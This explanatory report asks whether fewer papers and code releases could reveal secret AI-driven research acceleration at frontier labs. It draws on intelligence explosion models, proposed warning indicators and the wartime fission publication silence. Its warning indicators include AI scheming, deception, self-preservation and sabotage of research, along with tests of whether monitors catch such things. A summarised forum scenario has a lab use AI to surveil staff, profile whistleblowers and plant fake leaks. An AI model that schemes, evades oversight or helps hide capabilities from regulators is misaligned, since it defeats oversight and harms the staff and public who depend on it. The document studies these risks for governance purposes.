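# Falling publication and code release as a sign of secret research acceleration at AI labs

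## Why might fewer papers and code releases point to hidden research acceleration?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. They have published a good deal of their research, and they now use their own models for a growing part of that work. If those models greatly sped up a lab's research and the lab kept quiet about it, outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs. One possible sign is that the lab releases fewer papers, less code and fewer downloadable models.

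AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. That work includes writing and debugging code, generating training data, monitoring experiments and deciding which ideas get computing time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a closed workshop on the subject, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. One participant, a frontier lab employee, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Lab researchers often start using a new model before its public release. This is one form of internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it.

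Research acceleration is an increase in the pace of a lab's AI research caused by AI R&D automation. A lab can have this automation without much acceleration. If coding takes up half of a project and AI cuts the coding time to nothing, the project runs at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Toner and colleagues use this principle, known as Amdahl's law, in one of their scenarios, where AI research stays at a manageable pace because some steps are hard to automate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that labs will need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

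### The feedback loop

The worry is that a lab builds an AI system that can do AI research, the system helps build a better one, and the better one does the next round of research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations might number only in the double digits. A lab with a capable AI researcher could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

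Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether such a loop could run away without new computing hardware, in a hypothesised "software-only intelligence explosion". Software here means everything except the chips: model designs, training methods, data, and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more effort.

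A single number, r, captures the contest. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose r is 2. When total effort doubles, software becomes four times as efficient, so the same chips carry four times the workforce. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one, but with four times the workers it is over in half the time. The one after that takes a quarter of the time, and progress runs away. Now suppose r is 0.5. The workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.4 while the work still doubles, so each round takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the loop fizzles. (In general each round takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, which puts the dividing line at r = 1.)

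Eth and Davidson judge from past trends that r is probably above 1. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and after allowing for this they put r at roughly 0.5 to 2, so it could fall on either side of 1. Training time also slows progress, because a large run can take months. But runs might get shorter as software improves. If the first takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. They put the probability of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI can do all of AI R&D and that nobody intervenes. They give this estimate somewhat reluctantly, and it rests on a simple model and patchy data.

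An outside observer would see little of this loop, because the lab would need no new chip factory or data centre. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI involve tracking hardware, and that software progress is hard to observe from outside. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which enormous acceleration happens in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world.

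An Effective Altruism Forum post, *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1*, argues that an AI company might want to hide an acceleration in its research and might be able to. A lab could fear that rivals would redouble their efforts, or that its government would shut it down or take it over. It could keep selling weaker models for revenue. Data centres that serve customers look much like those that run internal AI agents, and an AI workforce is easier to monitor than a human one. The post also lists serious objections: labs must keep raising money, employees leak, foreign intelligence services are watching, and training strong models may require contact with customers. One commenter thought the evidence so far pointed away from secrecy. The post judges the scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", which seems like enough reason to look for signs of it, but not to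 presume that any particular lab is doing it.

### What a lab's silence would be silence about

Published output is everything a lab makes public about its research, and papers are the main part. Many first appear as preprints, which researchers post before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. A paper normally describes a method and gives enough results for others to judge it, and its author list shows who at the lab has been working on what. Conference presentations provide much the same information. Research blog posts tend to come out sooner and give less detail. Released code lets other people rerun or build on the work. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, lets them test its abilities directly, though the lab may not release the method for making it.

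The technical reports and system cards released with a new model describe how it performs and which safety tests the lab ran, but give less detail about how the lab built it. In 2024, many frontier labs stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the long first phase of training (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). These documents occasionally touch on automation. For example, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 included a staff survey on whether the model could replace a junior researcher. But model reports cover single models at the time of public release (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026), and leave out how the company organises its research and how much of it AI agents do.

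Suppose a lab has published at a steady rate for years, then starts publishing less while its staff, money and computing power keep growing. More research effort should produce more findings, so one would infer that the lab is keeping them to itself. The wartime silence on nuclear fission made this kind of reasoning famous.

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers publishes 200 papers a year, then grows to 1,500 researchers and publishes 120. At the old rate per researcher it would have published 300, so 180 papers seem to be missing. The whole argument depends on the baseline of 300, which is the output one would expect if the lab's research had not accelerated. Even an abrupt change inside the lab would show up late because of publication lag, the time between finishing a piece of research and its appearing in public.

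It is tempting to slide from here to the conclusion, but three separate claims are in play.

- The lab publishes less. An observer can check this by counting, given some care about what to count.
- The lab is hiding something. The 180 missing papers may never have existed, for instance because the new staff went to work on products. A count cannot tell a paper that managers held back from a paper that nobody wrote.
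- What the lab hides is research acceleration. A lab that makes discoveries at an entirely ordinary pace can still have trade secrets, and it can lock them up more tightly than it used to.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A lab can also speed up its research without hiding it. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

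### What specialists propose to watch

Several groups drew up lists of warning signs in 2026. The three most relevant do not include a count of publications.

The CSET workshop's list has fourteen indicators in three groups. Three are broad abilities: completing tasks that take people a long time, coping with "messy" tasks whose goals are vague, and picking up new skills on the fly. Four are test scores on AI research work, from software engineering and running experiments up to having ideas and setting strategy, and for the upper two Toner and colleagues knew of no existing tests. The remaining seven are signs from inside the companies:

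- how the lab divides its R&D spending
- whom it hires and lays off
- how large and difficult the tasks are that it delegates to AI
- which new kinds of task fall to its human researchers
- how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how fast its training techniques improve
- what its researchers say about all this

One suggested measure of delegation is the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship, and this is the closest entry on the list to a measure of papers. The participants generated and ranked a longer set, and the published list is explicitly incomplete, so a sign's absence from it doesn't mean they judged the sign worthless.

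Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026. Five come from experiments: AI scores on research tasks, comparisons of those scores with the scores of human and mixed teams, tests of whether a lab's oversight would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Two come from staff surveys, on productivity gains and on AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three track daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four are organisational: the number of researchers, how computing power is divided among activities, computing's share of R&D spending, and the list of actions that AI systems may take without approval.

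*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), borrows a method that intelligence services developed in the Cold War to foresee missile launches and troop movements. Its seven indicators all concern what AI systems do: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that the training got subtly wrong, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Self-improving AI comes under drift, and its signs would be unlogged changes to a model or unexpected retraining, which outsiders could hardly see.

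*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a publication signal. The paper is about open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public information, and it suggests watching for unusual shifts in a lab's public hiring, procurement or research activity that depart from its stated plans. However, it proposes this as a way to detect an escaped AI agent, and it doesn't say whether a rise or a fall in research activity would be alarming. For code, it looks for spikes in public repositories, which is the opposite of a lab releasing less code.

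Sorting the proposals by who can observe them explains much of the appeal of counting papers.

| What to watch | Who proposes it | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Toner and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Yes, but only for models the lab has released |
| Researcher headcount and hiring | Toner and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Partly, from sources such as LinkedIn |
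| Division of computing power | Chan and colleagues | Roughly, from spending; not in detail |
| Lead of internal over public models | Toner and colleagues | Only if the lab discloses it |
| Tasks and decisions that AI takes over | Toner and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Only if the lab discloses it |
| Scheming, deception and similar behaviour | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Partly, from experiments and known incidents |
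| Shifts in public research activity | Bollinger and colleagues | Yes |

The two metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend outsiders estimate from public sources, headcount and computing power, are hard to interpret on their own. A falling headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could just as well rise. The newest proposals depend even more on company data. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues suggested, among other things, planting flaws in AI agents' work and measuring how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers, which only a lab or someone with its permission can do.

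Labs disclose information about research automation voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own metrics. Toner and colleagues note that a company may also share information selectively to attract investment, which gives it a reason to emphasise automation, while Chan and colleagues note that it may understate automation for fear of government intervention. By contrast, anyone can count published papers and code, for every lab and for years back, without asking the company how automated its research has become, although the company still decides what to publish.

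## Has a sudden silence in the scientific literature ever exposed a secret programme?

It has at least once, although spies had already reported much of the secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on uranium. He correctly concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. According to the historical record, the missing papers played a smaller part in exposing the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, than they do in popular versions of the story.

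### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

In December 1938, scientists in Germany found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. None of this was secret. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it.

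Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another, but leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. In January 1939 he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

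Szilard's plan still came close to working. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back the Columbia group's results. Under the plan, physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers.

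Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would stick to the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for his work. He had also seen a press report which wrongly implied that the Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Within a week, German researchers were meeting under the Ministry of Education to coordinate work on fission, according to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

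When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of possible military use. American scientists kept publishing, so Szilard tried to stop individual papers. He held back one of his own on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but gave in when George Pegram, a senior Columbia colleague, later asked the same. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper describing, without quite realising it, the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

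On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a small group. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates. Weart finds that within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything that American journals printed about fission, without government participation.

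### What Soviet readers noticed

Flerov had a personal reason to follow the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and had reported this "spontaneous fission" in the *Physical Review*. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research stopped and Flerov joined the air force. In his spare time he looked for new work on uranium. He soon noticed that foreign articles on the subject, which used to appear regularly, had stopped, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. After leading physicists and officials practically ignored his letters (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*), he wrote to Stalin.

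The missing papers were only part of Flerov's case. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes another 1942 letter, to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, that included pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Flerov already believed a bomb was possible, and the silence suggested to him that foreigners believed it too.

Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical matters for Soviet foreign intelligence, also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium. He asked his stations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was going on. Shamberg gives no date for this request.

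A third piece of testimony comes from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant and biographer. He recalled that the Americans had not responded at all to Flerov's discovery of spontaneous fission, and that this helped convince the Soviets that there was an American bomb project. The American physicist Herbert York recorded the remark in a book years later, and Ptak, a bookseller, quotes it.

Because the discovery dates from 1940, some popular accounts have Soviet physicists working out the secret in that year. The historians' evidence favours 1942. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, in The New York Review of Books, places Flerov's discovery of the gap after the invasion, when he was already trying and failing to get nuclear research restarted, and dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942. (Shamberg puts the letter in the middle of that year.)

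The actions of Soviet institutions in 1940 and 1941 also fit the later date. Plokhy traces the start of organised Soviet uranium work to a front-page article on uranium research in the *New York Times* of 5 May 1940. George Vernadsky, a Russian historian at Yale, posted it to his father, a leading geochemist in the Soviet Union, who lobbied for a uranium programme and got a commission by the end of July. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) likewise credits a *New York Times* article of 1940 with alerting Soviet researchers to the American and German work. In October two physicists in Kharkiv proposed a uranium bomb, and military experts rejected the idea in January 1941. In April the head of the uranium commission rejected it too, calling the practical use of atomic energy a more or less distant aim. That would be an odd thing for him to write if Soviet physicists generally believed that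 the Americans were hard at work on a bomb.

Golovin's remark is broadly consistent with this. He named a piece of evidence but did not say when it persuaded anyone, and a missing reply starts to look strange only after some time has passed. The American censorship began in the summer of 1940, nearly two years before Flerov wrote to Stalin.

### How much did the silence add to the spies' reports?

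Soviet agents had learned the secret before he did. Their most important find was the report of the MAUD Committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was possible. In July 1941 the committee reported that one could be built in two to three years with about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium.

| When | What reached Soviet scientists or officials | What happened next |
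|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | The *New York Times* article | A uranium commission by the end of July |
| September and October 1941 | Spies' reports on British plans, including the MAUD report | No action |
| March 1942 | A letter to Stalin from Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, summarising the British work | Further discussion, but no project yet |
| April to mid-1942 | Flerov's letter to Stalin | Nobody knows whether Stalin saw it |
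| September 1942 | A directive drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, after further intelligence about German work | Stalin signed it, and a small project began |

Flerov could infer that a secret existed, but the MAUD report, which Moscow had received about six months earlier, gave the amount of uranium a bomb would need and described how to obtain it. Historians therefore give most of the credit to espionage. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists to secret reports about Britain and the United States. Shamberg judges that Flerov's letter was not decisive, and the review of Holloway's book leaves open whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

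Some Russian accounts instead give the decisive role to a letter that Flerov sent to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science on the State Defence Committee. Kaftanov and Ioffe proposed a research centre for nuclear weapons in the spring of 1942, and Flerov may have influenced them. But Kaftanov could have had other reasons, and the spies' reports were already on file.

The silence might also have helped by making the spies' reports easier to believe. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Beria suspected the British of feeding him disinformation, partly because his agents' material seemed too good. Stalin was also sceptical. A foreign government can easily plant a false document on a spy, but it would have much more trouble getting physicists at rival universities to stop publishing just to mislead Moscow.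 Flerov's observation was therefore, in principle, a useful independent check, but there is no good evidence that Stalin or Beria treated it as one.

Even though it knew the secret, the Soviet government did little for three years. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima.

### Silences that meant something else

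Flerov drew the same conclusion about Germany as about Britain and America, because German physicists had stopped publishing too. Germany was indeed hiding a uranium project. But Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Germans essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb, and he cited an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the project in total. Someone reading the journals could not have distinguished it from the project that built the bomb.

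The silence could also mislead because it began before the large American project did. When Breit's committee began its work in the summer of 1940, the American government's own uranium committee was all but inactive, and President Roosevelt approved a serious exploration of the bomb only in October 1941. Physicists had withheld their results because they feared what Germany might do with them. A Soviet physicist who noticed the gap immediately would have been right to infer secrecy, but wrong to infer a huge American project, though that inference was sound by 1942.

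Soviet physicists also stopped publishing on fission. They had published excellent work in 1939 and 1940, but the war ended their research. Kurchatov went off to protect ships from magnetic mines. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in late 1941 would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a bomb project.

Few Americans were following the Soviet journals. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, many American officials said they were astonished. Two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, later went through the pre-war Soviet papers and found that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any in the world. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes the journals as lying almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress. Officials who had overlooked the published papers were unlikely to notice when papers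 stopped appearing.

### A secret that left no gap

Public-key cryptography is a counterexample. Traditional codes require two people to share a secret key before they can communicate. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps another private to decrypt those messages. Secure internet traffic depends on public-key systems.

James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a second in 1974. Academics in the United States then made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not make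 its earlier work public until 1997.

Nobody could have detected this by reading journals, because there was very little open research on cryptography in 1970 and the three men had not been publishing regularly on the subject. They also needed no factories and hardly any staff, since their secret consisted of a few ideas that they wrote up in internal documents.

In the fission story, too, nobody outside a small circle could notice that Turner's plutonium paper and Fermi's carbon measurement were missing, because nobody else knew they existed. Both were among the most valuable secrets of 1940. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and gave up on graphite. Flerov could see that the general flow of uranium papers had stopped, but not which discoveries were being withheld.

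### What makes a silence readable

The silence in the fission literature was unusually easy to interpret. A similar inference in another field would need most of the following conditions, and it is unclear how many of them AI labs meet.

- People must have been publishing a lot beforehand. Turner reviewed the field in January 1940 and cited nearly a hundred papers from the first year after the discovery of fission, or about eight a month. When a subject normally produces two papers a year, an empty year means little. GCHQ's cryptographers had a normal rate of roughly zero.

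- The topic has to be narrow enough for a reader to say whether a paper belongs to it. Flerov could search for uranium. Had the Americans hidden one promising technique within a broad field, the other papers in that field would have covered the gap.

- It helps if the missing authors are well known. Everyone in nuclear physics expected to hear from Fermi. A newcomer such as Cocks can do important secret work without anyone wondering where his papers have gone.

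- The authors need to stop at about the same time. Joliot's refusal in 1939 kept the subject in the journals. In 1940 Breit succeeded partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of one editor, so a single arrangement could halt almost all of them. This made the secrecy effective, and it also made the gap conspicuous.

- Somebody has to be looking who knows what ought to be there. Flerov understood the physics, and he had published a discovery that deserved an answer.

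- The reader must be able to rule out innocent explanations. Flerov was on weaker ground here than the usual story suggests, because war work was pulling physicists out of their normal research everywhere. The American physicist Isidor Rabi, for example, turned down a senior post at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos because he thought that radar was more urgent. From the journals alone, a physicist who had left for radar looked the same as one who had left to build a bomb.

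- There should be some other way to check. Kvasnikov responded to the gap more usefully than anyone else in the story: he treated it as a reason to send people to look.

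## Would automated research make a lab publish less, or more?

A lab that automates its research has reasons both to stop publishing and to continue, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb had strong reasons to stop and hardly any to continue. Several of the lab's reasons would change how much it publishes even if nobody there cared about secrecy.

A lab's published output depends on how many findings it makes and on what share of them it releases. Research acceleration raises the number of findings more or less by definition. It could raise or lower the share released, and most of the argument is about which.

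### Reasons to publish less

A research secret is worth more if AI systems do the research, because its benefits compound. Suppose a lab finds a way to get the same performance from 10% less computing power. Normally it saves 10% until its rivals find the method too. If AI systems do the research, the lab can also use the saved computing power to run more of them and find the next improvement sooner. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that the first company with transformative internal systems will gain a compounding advantage in research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the revenue from selling access to a model may become small compared with the value of using it in-house.

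How strongly the advantage compounds depends on r, the number in Eth and Davidson's model of the feedback loop. If two labs run the same loop six months apart, the follower falls further behind in relative terms when r is above 1. It gradually catches up when r is below 1, and the secret is then worth little more than an ordinary one. Managers don't know r either, and they might restrict publication just because it could be high. Papers would then start to disappear before research had sped up.

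Other findings would become outdated before anyone wrote them up. A conference paper takes months to write, review and present, so there is little point in starting one about a model that the lab will replace in three months. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that since 2019 newer models have overcome the measured limitations of older ones within months. A lab in this position might write a blog post instead, or nothing, so it could publish fewer papers without anyone deciding to hide anything.

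Automated research would also leave staff less time for papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. At a lab, the people qualified to check a paper are mostly the ones directing the agents, and the lab probably gains more from the next experiment than from the paper.

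A lab might publish less because fewer of its staff would know what there was to publish. The blog post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that when a lab builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task), only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know what the latest systems can do. Everyone else at the lab could keep publishing, but not about its most important work.

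A lab that forbids publishing may also lose researchers, who want papers with their names on them to help them get their next job. AI systems don't change jobs, so as they take over more of the work, the lab has less need to let people publish. However, the humans who remain could be very valuable and might still insist on publishing.

### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

Several of these reasons appear in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, the forum post that argues a company could hide a runaway acceleration and might want to. The post suggests three possible explanations for why labs now build largely in public: founders like it, a famous product attracts staff, and investors want to see users and revenue. But founders could change their minds if secrecy promised faster progress, and hiring would matter less once AI systems did the work.

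The lab would still need to fund the work. The post's main guess at the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, from a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have financed projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon natural gas project. The lab could also sell limited access to its best models to industries that pay very well for intellectual work, such as quantitative finance.

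The post then describes how the lab might keep the secret. It would replace many researchers, particularly junior ones, with AI systems, and move those people to other teams so that outsiders didn't notice an exodus. AI systems would monitor internal computers for leaks and profile employees to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. The lab would split the remaining staff into teams that knew little about one another's work. This would normally slow research, but AI assistants could give employees information as they needed it. If somebody raised the alarm, the public might dismiss it as the usual hype. The explosion might also take only a few months.

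One commenter doubted the premise. The scenario seemed to require a sudden jump in ability that was also enormously valuable, whereas competition tends to reduce the value of being slightly ahead, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The post's author replied that progress could be smooth inside the company and look abrupt outside it. If a lab keeps to its usual release schedule while its research accelerates, each public model will improve on the last by more than before. This is a fair answer, but it also weakens the case for secrecy, since outsiders could see those larger jumps. (A lab could release weaker models to disguise them.)

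The commenters also discussed whistleblowing. One suggestion was that a company could constantly arrange fake leaks about intelligence explosions so that nobody would believe a real one. Another was that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself, internal correspondence or copies of internal papers. Researchers still have to write up unpublished work for their colleagues, as GCHQ's cryptographers did.

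Much depends on whether rivals would speed up if they knew of a lab's breakthrough. *Training AGI in Secret* predicts that lab leaders will fear this. Its author once shared the fear, but now thinks rivals will be racing about as hard as they can regardless. If so, a lab would lose little by announcing a breakthrough, though it could still lose a great deal by explaining how it was done.

AI researchers disagree about whether labs will release models capable of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The most common argument for keeping them internal was competitive advantage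 (12 interviews), followed by the shortage of computing power (10). The main argument for release was financial pressure to sell (10). The sample is small and not random, and these answers are about releasing models rather than papers, so they are only indirect evidence on publication, since a lab can keep a model internal and still publish what the model discovers.

### Reasons to publish more

The simplest reason to expect more publication is that drafting a paper takes less work. A researcher can give an agent the code and results from a finished experiment and get back a draft. Minor findings that nobody would have bothered to write up become worth publishing when the write-up takes only an afternoon, although someone still has to check the draft and a manager may still have to approve it.

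Discoveries made by AI are also good advertising. A customer may not care about a benchmark score, but a model that solves a famous problem is obviously powerful.

Investors and recruits want to see progress as well. One startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that others overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must keep showing investors revenue growth. Regulators ask for information too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, explain that California's law SB 53 requires companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe how a model has helped develop other models. Neither the law nor the code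 requires a research paper, and much of this material goes to regulators privately. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level summaries for the public and sensitive details for trusted third parties.

A lab can share its safety findings while keeping its training methods secret. Safety findings build trust and usually help rivals less than training methods would. But a detailed account of a lab's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them.

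These pressures would affect different kinds of output at different speeds. The timings below are rough inferences, not measurements.

| Pressure | Effect | Output it changes most | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets compound | Less | Papers and code on training methods | Months after managers tighten the rules, possibly before any acceleration |
| Findings go stale | Less | Conference papers | Gradually, as research speeds up |
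| Staff direct and check AI systems | Less | Papers of all kinds | Within months |
| Fewer people know | Less | Conference talks, and papers by leading researchers | Talks almost at once, papers some months later |
| AI researchers need no publication record | Less | Papers of all kinds | Probably years, as human staff become less important |
| Drafting gets cheap | More | Preprints and blog posts | Weeks to months |
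| Discoveries advertise models | More | Blog posts, proofs and papers outside AI | Days to weeks after a discovery |
| Investors, recruits and regulators want evidence | More | Model reports and progress figures | At each funding round, release or legal deadline |
| Labs share safety findings | More | Safety papers and system cards | Mostly around model releases |

### Do researchers who use AI write more?

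The best-known estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts, compared its choice of words with the originals, and used the differences to flag newer abstracts probably written with AI. They counted an author as an AI user from the month of that author's first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors with no flagged papers, users then posted 36% more preprints a month on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology), and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

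Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the increase. For example, a researcher with three projects nearly finished has more reason than most to try a writing tool, and would have posted more papers even without it.

The way Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption can also produce a false increase in output, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. If a detector flagged 20% of papers at random, an author who posted one paper in a month would have a 20% chance of a flag, but an author who posted three would have a 49% chance. Apparent adoption would therefore tend to fall in a busy month. The month before adoption cannot contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be quiet. Kusumegi and colleagues measured later output against that month, which makes ordinary months look productive. If papers arrive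 at random at a steady rate, output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of papers flagged, so a p of 20% produces a false increase of 25%.

Renault and colleagues found the same thing in real data. When they repeated the original analysis on arXiv papers, the increase averaged 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing an everyday word such as "data", the increase was 0.37. The method also gave an increase of 0.11 in the years before ChatGPT existed. They argue only that this design cannot reveal an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another study that linked AI use to 15% higher productivity in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also inferred AI use from the text.

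Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent carry out most of the analysis, counted arXiv submissions instead of guessing who used AI. Growth increased sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of models that could work by themselves for long periods. From December to September, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend, and those in mathematics were 27% above. The increase led arXiv to cap each person's submissions from October. Only the timing links the increase to the new models, but the increase is large.

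The increase did not extend to AI research. The number of papers in arXiv's main AI category was, if anything, slightly below its trend, which was already growth of 47% a year. The biggest increases came in fields that consist mostly of reasoning and writing. In particle physics, for example, annual growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. Measured against earlier trends, the two look much the same, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But work at AI labs, like experimental physics, needs scarce equipment. An agent can write up a training run in minutes, but doing another run still requires chips.

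Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found little sign of acceleration. Established arXiv authors were named on more papers than before, but their output was roughly flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The post predates the steepest part of the rise in mathematics. It also cites work on software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but releases by far less. Similarly, a lab whose researchers produce ten times as much code may have far fewer than ten times as many findings.

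### Publishing a result without the method

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result that shows how a lab can publish while keeping a secret. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released the proof in ordinary mathematical form and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

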